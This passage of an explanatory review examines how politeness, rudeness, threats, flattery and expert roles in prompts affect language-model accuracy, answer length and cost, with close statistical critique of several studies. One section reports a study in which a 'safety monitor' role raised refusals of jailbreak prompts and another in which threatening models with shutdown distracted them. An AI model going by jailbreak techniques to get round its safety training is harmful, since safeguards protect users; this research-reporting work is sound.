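In the 2025 column, the gap between very polite and very rude is 4 points, or two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar tested each pair of tones with a paired t-test on the ten runs. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between two tones over $R$ runs, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference from run to run, then

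$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{R}} .$$

The runs were nearly identical, so $s_d$ was small, which made $t$ large and the p-value small. With neutral prompts, for example, nine runs got 41 questions right (82%) and one got 42 (84%), for an average of 82.2%. Eight of the ten pairwise comparisons between tones were statistically significant.

That test measures whether GPT-4o would show the same gap if it took the same 50-question exam again. A user deciding how to phrase a request needs to know whether the gap would appear on other questions, and repeating the exam gives no information about that. If a model with no randomness answered two more questions correctly when the prompt included an insult, every run would show the same gap, so $s_d$ would be zero and $t$ would be infinite, but the evidence would still consist of two questions.

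To generalize to new questions, the test has to count questions. Let $b$ be the number that the model gets right only with the very rude prompt, and $c$ the number it gets right only with the very polite one. If tone makes no difference, each of these discordant questions is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When $b$ is larger than $c$, the exact p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} .$$

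This is McNemar's exact test. If two questions changed in favor of rudeness and none changed against it, $p$ is 2 × ¼ = 0.5. In other words, two coin tosses give the same result half the time. This is also the most favorable case for a net gain of two questions. If three questions changed one way and one the other, $p$ would be 0.63, and with four against two it would be 0.69. (The published scores are averages over runs, so the real pattern is a little messier than this.)

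In a 50-question test, at least six questions would have to change in the same direction for $p$ to fall below 0.05, even if none changed in the other, which is a gap of 12 points. The test therefore couldn't have detected a 4-point effect, and its result isn't evidence that tone has no effect.

The prompts also make the comparison less clear. Every prompt, including the rudest, contained an instruction that began "Please answer this multiple-choice question" and asked for only the letter. In the rude conditions, the model therefore received a polite request followed by an insult. One of the rude openings also told it to "try to focus", which urges effort as well as being insulting.

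### The repeat and a larger test

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reported the February 2026 results in a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*. Accuracy no longer rose steadily from polite to rude prompts. Neutral prompts scored lowest, and very polite and very rude prompts were 0.4 points apart. Run-level tests again found some significant differences, this time between neutral prompts and both extremes.

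Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also scored lowest with neutral prompts (84%) and highest with very rude ones (92%), a gap of four questions out of 50. Even if only those four results changed, the exact test would give p = 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, got nearly every question right in every tone, so the questions were too easy to show an effect in these two models.

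The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and two more tones, flattering and threatening. The flattering prompts told the model, for example, that it was "never wrong". The threatening ones mixed insults with threats such as "Answer this question, or you will face your death." The table shows accuracy in percent over ten runs.

| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
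|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

Flash Lite gave effectively the same answers in every run, which ruled out run-level tests. Dobariya and Kumar therefore used McNemar's test for this model, and its results are the most convincing in the paper. Compared with neutral prompts, flattery lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and very rude prompts by 3.9. All three drops were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the differences for polite, very polite and rude prompts were not.

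For the other three models, the paper reports only run-level tests, but we can roughly judge the results with the earlier formula for role prompts, which gives a chance difference a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$. If threats changed GPT-5 nano's result on 30% of the 570 questions, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, and its 11-point drop would be far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's 2-point drop under threats is less certain, since the standard deviation would be 1.3 points if 10% of its results changed. The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.3-point gain under threats is weaker still, although the paper reports an adjusted p-value of 0.004 for it.

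The same problem affects the analysis by subject. Dobariya and Kumar found that tone had a significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39 of the 57 subjects, with gaps of 18 to 23 points in the most sensitive ones. But each subject had only ten questions, so a 20-point gap is a difference of two questions. They acknowledge that ten questions are too few to generalize from.

The larger test shows that hostile or flattering text can seriously reduce some models' accuracy. The drop may come from the text's tone or its length, since the flattery and threats ran to two or three sentences and the neutral prompts had no opening. A control that opened with a few neutral, irrelevant sentences would have helped separate the two effects.

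### When the models reasoned first

Two months later, the same pair reran the 570 questions on the same four models for a study of computing costs, this time telling the models to show their reasoning before giving the letter of their answer. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), GPT-5 nano's accuracy stayed between 86.2% and 87.0% across all seven tones. The table compares the spread in accuracy across tones in the two tests, in percentage points.

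| Model | Letter only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 |

It's tempting to conclude that reasoning protects a model from the effects of tone. It may well do so, but several other things changed between the tests:

- A system message now told the model that it was an "AI tutor".
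- Each tone had a single new opening of 18 to 25 words, and the neutral prompts had one too.
- The new threat was that the model's "environment will be wiped", with no insults or talk of death.
- Some openings contained instructions about the task. The neutral one asked for "the single letter", and the rude one asked for no extra text.
- The temperature was zero for every model except GPT-5 nano, which didn't allow the setting, and the Gemini models could not use hidden reasoning.

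The last change can't explain GPT-5 nano's steadiness, because neither part of the change applied to that model. The milder threat might partly explain the steadiness. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a tester would have to run the May openings twice, asking once for a letter and once for reasoning.

The best tone also differed between the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts when it answered with a letter, but best with them when it reasoned first. Threats raised its accuracy in the first test but lowered it by 1.6 points in the second.

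In the reasoning test, Flash Lite scored 3 points lower with the rude opening than with the neutral one. Kumar and Dobariya counted 25 questions that it got wrong only after the rude opening, and the net loss of 17 implies that it got 8 wrong only after the neutral one. An exact test gives p = 0.005, or about 0.1 after correcting for the 21 possible pairs of tones. The rude opening also told the model to answer "immediately", which conflicts with an instruction to reason step by step, so rudeness itself may explain little of the loss.

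### Courtesy and irritation

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, better test the effect of "would you be so kind". They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects, using very polite, neutral and very rude prompts. They took the openings and the shared instruction from Dobariya and Kumar (2025), so their rude prompts also contained "Please answer".

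Unlike the earlier study, this one treated the questions as the sample. The researchers averaged each question's results over the runs, took the difference between two tones for every question, and computed a 95% confidence interval from those differences. If $d_i$ is the difference for question $i$, $\bar{d}$ their average and $s$ their standard deviation over $N$ questions, the interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{0.975,\,N-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

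More runs make each $d_i$ more precise, but only more questions increase $N$.

Cai and colleagues pooled the three subjects in each of two fields, science and humanities. Accuracy with very polite and neutral prompts differed by less than 0.8 points for every model in both fields, and none of these six differences was significant. Accuracy was slightly lower with very rude prompts. In the humanities, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and 1.4 points lower than with very polite ones. In science, GPT-4o mini scored 1.4 points lower with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. These three differences were the only significant ones among the 18 pooled comparisons.

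The paper emphasizes results for single subjects, such as a 3-point drop in philosophy scores with rude prompts for both GPT-4o mini and Llama. But only 4 of the 54 single-subject intervals excluded zero, and about three would do so by chance. The overall direction is more informative. In 36 comparisons between very rude prompts and another tone, the very rude prompts scored lower in 27 and higher in only 5. The comparisons share questions and prompts, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that insults slightly reduce accuracy.

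Most irritated users don't insult the model. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested the effect of irritation without insults on eight models that take speech input directly, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. A separate model rewrote 353 tasks as if by an impatient user who doubted that the assistant would answer carefully. The rewrites could not contain insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. A judge model and three expert reviewers checked that the rewrites kept everything in the original tasks.

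Frustrated wording changed accuracy by −3.9 to +2.6 points, and by no more than one point for six of the eight models. When Luo and colleagues asked the models in a separate call whether the speaker's voice sounded frustrated, the frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" replies by 41 to 75 points, so the models could detect the frustration even though most models' accuracy barely changed. A frustrated tone of voice, with the words unchanged, had no detectable effect on accuracy for seven of the eight models.

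Statements of emotion have given similar results. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. The added sentence usually changed accuracy little for all three models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings could seem relevant. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference.

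Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the best emotion for each question. They report more reliable gains than from any fixed emotion, whereas earlier attempts to pick the best role for each question mostly failed. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added expressions of anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement to prompts. Only anger lowered accuracy, and every average change was below 2%.

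In tests by Romanou and colleagues, ordinary paraphrases changed most recent models' multiple-choice scores by up to a point. Courtesy had a similarly small effect in the politeness studies, so a user can expect about the same accuracy on questions of this kind with or without "please".

### Threats, bribes and flattery

Some people recommend threatening models. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times with no addition to the prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions, including threats to punch the model or kick a puppy and offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer.

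Across the five models, 15 of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about four. Fourteen of the 15 came from the two Gemini models and included both gains and losses. The other was one of 16 comparisons for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. None of the additions significantly changed the overall accuracy of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini on either test.

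The largest losses in accuracy came from adding an email that said the model would be shut down if it failed to answer correctly every time, because the Gemini models sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question. This failure depends on how much the added text looks like a separate task, so a short threat may reduce accuracy less than a detailed one.

The largest gain, of almost 10 points, was for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt told the model it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would receive a billion dollars for fully completing the task. This prompt combined a role, a story, a reward and an instruction to be thorough, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them. The researchers treat the gain as a quirk of that model.

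Meincke and colleagues also report that accuracy on single questions swung by up to 36 points. These swings are less convincing than the ones in their earlier report, because each question was repeated only 25 times per prompt. If the model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two prompts has a standard deviation of 14 points from chance alone, and the largest of 198 such differences would be close to 40 points. Many questions are much easier or harder and would vary less, but some of the reported swings are probably noise.

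An informal test posted online used nine fixed phrases, including a threat, flattery, guilt and urgency, on six open models. The median score for writing Python code was 3.6% higher with flattery than with the plain prompt, and 2.6% higher with the threat. Scores on GPQA Diamond were lower with all nine phrases. But the estimated standard error was 2.8% for the coding test and 8.6% for GPQA, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. The tester ran each accuracy test only once.

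There is less evidence on flattery than on threats. Flattery's clearest effect is the 10-point drop for Flash Lite when it answered with only a letter. In the same test, GPT-5 nano lost about 4 points, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by half a point or less. When the flattery was shorter and the models reasoned before answering, none scored more than 1.4 points below their neutral-prompt scores.

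The effect of insults also varies by model. They sharply lowered Llama-2's score in 2024, lowered Flash Lite's by 4 points in 2026, and barely changed GPT-4o's. A company that expects abusive messages should therefore test the model it uses, particularly if that model is small and answers without reasoning. No model in these studies showed a gain from abuse that persisted when the wording or set-up changed.

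## What do roles and tone change besides accuracy?

A role or a change of tone can affect an answer's style, length and cost even when accuracy stays almost the same. Expert roles tend to make answers more technical and less clear, and a role about safety can make a model refuse harmful requests more often. Rude prompts sometimes produce shorter answers, but in the best-known test the rude prompts also told the model to be brief.

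### More depth, less clarity

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question under four prompts. The first had no role, and the second had a plain role such as "You are an expert economist". The other two used a longer description of one of 38 experts. For one of these, a program picked the description closest in meaning to the question. For the other, the program made a shortlist and Gemini Flash chose from it.

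A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored the answers on six qualities, using a five-point scale and without being told which prompt had produced each answer. The table leaves out the descriptions picked by the program alone, which had the lowest average.

| Quality | No role | Plain role | Long role chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
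| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |
| Published average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

Roles raised depth by 0.29 points and lowered clarity by 0.35. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average in the last row shows almost no effect. (A simple mean of the six scores is 4.33 both with no role and with the long role, so the published average must weight them differently, but the conclusion is the same.) Answers written in a role were longer, with more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations.

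Xiao and colleagues prompted some of this change themselves, because they wrote the long descriptions to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. The plain role better tests the effect of an identity alone. It produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity, and its safety scores were slightly lower than with no role.

The long role had the best average in medicine (4.457, against 4.394 with no role) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389). In the other four fields, having no role was best. The kind of question may matter more than the field. The long role raised the average by 0.03 points on 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, but lowered it by 0.12 on 284 requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

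### Style and safety against facts

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested roles on six fairly small open models. They wrote each of 12 roles at three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150. They had a judge model score conversations in eight categories on a scale of 1 to 10, tested factual knowledge with MMLU, and used three sets of harmful requests to measure how often the models refused.

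Their main result is a drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest roles and to 66.3% with the longest. In the same paper, a long "safety monitor" role raised refusals of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%, or from 42 to 56 of the 79 attempts. The five-token label "You are a safety monitor" gave half of that gain.

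Two examples show what the judge rewarded and penalized. One model was asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report. When given the role of a writer, it added a subject line, a greeting and a numbered list of points to comment on, and its score rose from 7 to 9. Another model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when given the role of a mathematician, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

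The next table compares each model with no added role to the same model with an expert role matched to the task. It leaves out the sixth model, Mixtral. The Qwen figures differ slightly from the headline figures.

| Model | Judged quality | MMLU accuracy (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 → 7.53 | 71.7 → 69.0 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 → 7.16 | 59.8 → 58.4 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
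| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 → 7.46 | 68.4 → 46.3 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 → 6.73 | 53.1 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 → 6.73 | 52.6 → 34.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The gain in refusals is fairly convincing for the first three models. But all the requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the tests can't show whether the role also made the models refuse harmless requests. The role didn't restore safety behavior in the last two models, which learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues think this training erased that behavior.

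The gain in style is less general than the paper's title suggests. Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, though the fall may be overstated because its score without a role looks oddly high for a model with less knowledge than Qwen or Llama. Each category had only ten questions. The largest gains in the headline comparison were 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science, while the margins of error listed for Qwen without a role range from 0.2 to 0.6.

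The largest drops in MMLU accuracy probably don't reflect lost knowledge. Llama's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when its role was a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant". The researchers used this role where they had no matching expert. It lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by only 6 points. The researchers scored the test by comparing the probabilities of the four option letters after five worked examples, so the role may have disturbed how the model started its reply. The losses of 1 to 3 points for Qwen and Mistral are easier to believe, and they fit the larger zero-shot tests, in which no role reliably raised accuracy.

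The choice of role hardly mattered for the R1 models. R1-Llama's score on reasoning questions rose from 5.35 to 6.35 with the matching expert role and to 6.24 on average across all 12 roles. The extra text seems to have helped more than the role's expertise.

To use the role only where it helps, Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on that imitates the role's answers, with a switch that turns it off for other requests. Qwen's judged quality then rose to 7.76 and its refusal rate to 63.7%, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

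### How far can a judge model be trusted?

To rate an open-ended answer, a program sends a judge model the question, the answer, a description of the quality to rate and a scale, then reads the number in the model's reply. There is usually no answer key. The accuracy scores from Xiao and colleagues are therefore ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker evidence than a count of correct answers.

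Xiao and colleagues warn that their judging may favor long, structured answers with professional terminology, and expert roles add these features. Some of the gain in depth could come from this preference. The loss of clarity is more convincing, since a preference for long answers would be expected to mask it.

When a judge compares two answers, it may also favor whichever comes first. To account for this when choosing answers to train their add-on, Hu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win for the role only if its answer won both times. For their scores, they used Qwen3-32B as the judge, but they cite an earlier finding about a different model, GPT-4, which agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time.

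A better check is to have people rate some of the same answers. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) had a model count the separate useful facts in a cooking assistant's replies. On 158 test items, the model's counts correlated with human counts at 0.70, while two people's counts correlated with each other at 0.73. The model was nearly as reliable as a second person, but it was off by 0.8 facts on average, which is a lot when a typical recipe step has about two. Averaging over thousands of replies removes random errors but not a consistent bias toward one style.

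### One sentence of identity

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, tested how much an identity changes a judgment that has no right answer. They wrote 24 stories about everyday help, such as sharing an umbrella with a classmate, and had 48 Chinese students read them as either the helper or the person helped. Students who read as the person helped rated that person's gratitude at 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who read as the helper rated it at 3.41. The fitted gap was 0.76 points.

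Twelve models then rated the same stories, 30 times for each version. Their gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.73 points and were on average 0.44 points smaller than the human gap. The researchers repeated the test with a system message that said, in Chinese, "You are a Chinese university student" and asked for the model's own genuine impressions. The gap widened in 10 of the 12 models, but only by 0.10 points on average, less than a quarter of the shortfall. The largest increase was 0.21 points, for DeepSeek-Pro.

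Even that small change may not come entirely from the identity, since the message also asked for a first-person answer. Translating the stories into English, without assigning an identity, changed the gap by −0.16 to +0.22 points in the six models tested. Changing the story had a much clearer effect, with the models' gratitude ratings rising by 1.2 to 1.8 points when the help was urgently needed rather than not needed at all. A researcher who uses a model in place of a survey participant can't assume that naming the participant's background will reproduce that person's point of view.

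### Courtesy in three languages

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of tone and answer quality, with 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies. Its prompt collection, PLUM, has 100 prompts in each of five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish. Five models answered every prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite one and once after a rude one.

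Mehta and colleagues computed eight scores with formulas and small classifiers rather than a judge model, then averaged them into one quality score between 0 and 1.

| Measure | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Similarity in meaning between neighboring sentences |
| Clarity | Share of sentences that a classifier accepts as grammatical |
| Depth | How widely the words spread over different topics |
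| Responsiveness | Probability that the reply fits the prompt, minus the probability that it contradicts it |
| Context retention | Similarity in meaning to the earlier conversation |
| Lack of toxicity | One minus a classifier's toxicity score |
| Conciseness | Number of distinct ideas divided by number of tokens |
| Readability | A formula based on sentence length and syllables per word |

These measures take little compute and give the same result every time, but none of them measures whether the reply is true. A reply that repeated one sentence over and over would get a perfect score for coherence. The readability formula was designed for English, and the grammar classifier was trained on English sentences, so the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish may be due more to the measures than to the models.

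The next table averages the published scores over the five models.

| Tone | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand..." | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but..." | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Blunt | "Seriously? You don't already know...?" | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand..." | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
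| Plain command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

In English, the plain command scored highest. The differences between tones were statistically significant only in Spanish, where blunt and condescending prompts scored higher than friendly ones. Mehta and colleagues suggest that models have learned a Spanish preference for assertive speech. That is possible, but we can't tell from the scores whether the cause is such a preference or differences in how the measures handle Spanish replies.

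They also report that politeness improves quality by up to 11%, but that figure seems to come from the tone of the earlier conversation, not of the prompt itself. Llama 3 scored 0.639 in English after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of 10.6%. Across all five models, the difference was 0.03 points, which was significant in English but not in the other two languages.

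Mehta and colleagues found that a rude conversation mainly lowered context retention and clarity. The context retention measure may account for part of this effect. It compares the reply with the earlier prompts, so if those prompts contain insults, an ordinary helpful reply will resemble them less.

### The 44% difference in cost

AI companies usually charge developers for each token a model reads and writes, so longer answers cost more. Kumar and Dobariya measured answer length in their reasoning-first test of 570 exam questions. The table shows the average number of tokens each model wrote after each opening, along with anything the opening said about effort, speed or length.

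| Opening | Effort, speed or length | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Nothing | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | Nothing | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | "carefully" | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | "the single letter" | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | No "extra text"; "immediately" | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
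| Very rude | No "useless commentary"; "right now" | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | "instantly" | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

The widely quoted figure of 44.3% is how much shorter Flash Lite's average response was with the neutral opening than with the polite one, so it doesn't measure the effect of rudeness. The rude opening made this model write 35% more than the neutral one. For the other three models, the range was 13% to 23%.

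Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Kumar as saying that "Rude, threatening language expressing urgency elicits shorter responses". This fairly summarizes the results for the two OpenAI models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers after the threat.

Kumar and Dobariya divided each model's accuracy by its average number of tokens. GPT-4o gave 399 correct answers per 100,000 tokens with the rude opening and 325 with the neutral one. Flash Lite did best with the neutral opening, giving 72 correct answers per 100,000 tokens, and gave 40 with the polite one.

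Shorter answers were sometimes less accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude opening used 9% fewer tokens than the neutral one but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On one physics question, Flash Lite wrote 10,358 tokens and answered correctly after the neutral opening, but wrote only 435 and answered incorrectly after the rude one. That pair of replies changes the difference between the two average token counts by 17 tokens.

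### Tone or a request for brevity?

The study is hard to interpret because, as the second column of that table shows, every neutral or hostile opening asked for a short or fast answer, and none of the polite or flattering ones did. In three of the four models, every opening that asked for brevity or speed produced shorter answers than every opening that didn't. The shorter answers could be due to rudeness or to these instructions.

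A test can separate the two by combining each tone with and without the same instruction. These token counts are invented.

| | No length instruction | "Keep it short" |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 280 | 215 |
| Rude | 275 | 210 |

Comparing the polite and rude prompts, each with and without the instruction, shows that rudeness saved 5 tokens and the instruction saved 65. A researcher who compared only the polite prompt without the instruction and the rude prompt with it would find a saving of 70 tokens and might attribute it all to rudeness.

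Bennett (2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models in *Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, a study for the software company Arize. Much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared when he separated tone from instructions to keep answers short.

Two further studies found that a lack of courtesy can make answers longer. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite 15,961 real ChatGPT requests in the opposite tone, changing the length of each by at most five tokens. For example, a request that began "Can you please" became "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder". GPT-4-Turbo then answered both versions of each request.

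Answers to the prompts without politeness averaged 496 tokens, and answers to the polite ones averaged 483, about 3% fewer. The published difference is 14 tokens because it adjusts for the polite prompts being two tokens longer. At the price the researchers use, $12 per million output tokens, 14 extra tokens on each of a million requests would cost $168.

When 401 people rated a sample of the answers, their quality ratings did not differ significantly, although the sample covered only 20 pairs of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote about 79% of the polite prompts, while users wrote about 79% of the others, so some of the difference between the answers may come from the rewriting. The non-polite prompts were ordinary commands, so the study provides little evidence about insults.

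Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 cooking conversations in which one model played the user and another the assistant. They separated terse users, who said things like "next", from rude ones, who criticized and insulted the assistant. This table shows how many words the assistant wrote for each recipe step.

| Assistant | Terse user | Polite user | Rude user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 43 | 50 | 66 |
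| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 53 | 63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30 | 38 | 44 |

Replies to rude users were 16% to 32% longer than replies to polite users but contained about the same number of useful facts. Terse users got the shortest replies and, in all three models, fewer useful facts than polite users. The profiles also differed in what the users asked, so the table doesn't measure tone alone. Still, the replies differed enough that studies should treat rudeness and brevity separately.

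A developer who wants shorter answers can ask for them. Alavi and colleagues asked a model "What is earthing?" and requested 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 tokens. The answers had 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306 tokens, respectively. As the researchers say, this shows that models can't control their length exactly, but requesting 100 tokens instead of 300 still made the answer 61% shorter. Adding courtesy in their main experiment shortened answers by about 3%.

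## Why would words that add no information change the answer?

Even adding "please" slightly shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, which can change the model's answer, mainly when two answers are almost equally likely. It is much less clear why a particular wording favors one answer over another. The best-known explanation, that models do better with familiar phrases, has only patchy support.

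### Borderline and settled questions

Let $m$ be the model's log-odds for the right answer against its strongest rival, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Ignoring all other answers, and supposing that a new wording adds $\delta$ to $m$, the chance of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\delta)}} .$$

The size and direction of $\delta$ can vary by question. This table shows the percent chance of a correct answer for shifts of 1.5 in each direction.

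| Question | $m$ | No shift | Shift of +1.5 | Shift of −1.5 | Average of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, right | 4 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
| Leaning right | 2 | 88.1 | 97.1 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| Borderline | 0 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 18.2 | 50.0 |
| Settled, wrong | −4 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The two shifts produce results 64 points apart on the borderline question, about as far as GPT-4o's largest swings between "Please" and "I order you", but only 7 points apart on the settled questions. If a wording helps about as many questions as it hurts, its average effect is small. Random shifts still slightly lower a strong model's score, because when the model is almost certain to answer correctly, a shift can lower that chance more than it can raise it.

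At temperature zero, a shift changes the answer only if it takes $m$ across zero.

A shift in the same direction on every question would change the average, but only slightly on an easy test. Adding 0.1 to $m$ raises the chance of a right answer by 2.5 percentage points on a borderline question, but by less than 0.2 points on a question where $m$ is 4.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer options on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found the pattern that this arithmetic predicts. A small model with 57% accuracy went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158, so about 30% of its results changed while its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. GPT-5, with 99% accuracy, went from right to wrong on three questions and from wrong to right on two. Much of the small model's change was probably random,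 because when Ku asked it each question five times without shuffling, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

The effects of emotional sentences also seem inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues found that different questions did better with different emotions. They trained a small model to select an emotion for each question, using the results of trying all six emotions on every training question. Its selections improved performance, which suggests that some of the effects can be predicted from the question, although similar attempts with roles mostly failed.

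### Proposed causes

The arithmetic explains which answers are likely to change, but not what causes the shift. Some explanations below involve *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

| Proposed cause | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Correlated predictability with accuracy over many prompts |
| Habits from later training | Compared models with and without that training |
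| Single influential words | Changed one word of the prompt and counted changed answers |
| Differences in hidden states | Copied hidden states from one wording's run into another's |
| Emotion-like representations | Added an emotion's pattern to the hidden states |

Copying hidden states and adding emotion patterns are experiments that intervene inside the model. Changing a word in the prompt is also an experiment, but it can show only that the word affects the answer, not how. The evidence on familiar wording is only correlational.

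### Familiar wording

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that a prompt works better the more often it, or something like it, appears in the training text. They first searched one model's training text for 108 wordings of a single task, but found only nine of them. They therefore used *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, as a substitute. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th of $N$ tokens before seeing it, then

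$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A text whose tokens each had a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

The researchers tested roughly 100 to 180 wordings per task. When sorting news articles by topic, OPT-175B, an older open model, was 40.9% accurate with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% accurate with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for two large models, which should be negative if the hypothesis is right.

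| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions in text | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Grammatical errors | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.14 | −0.08 |

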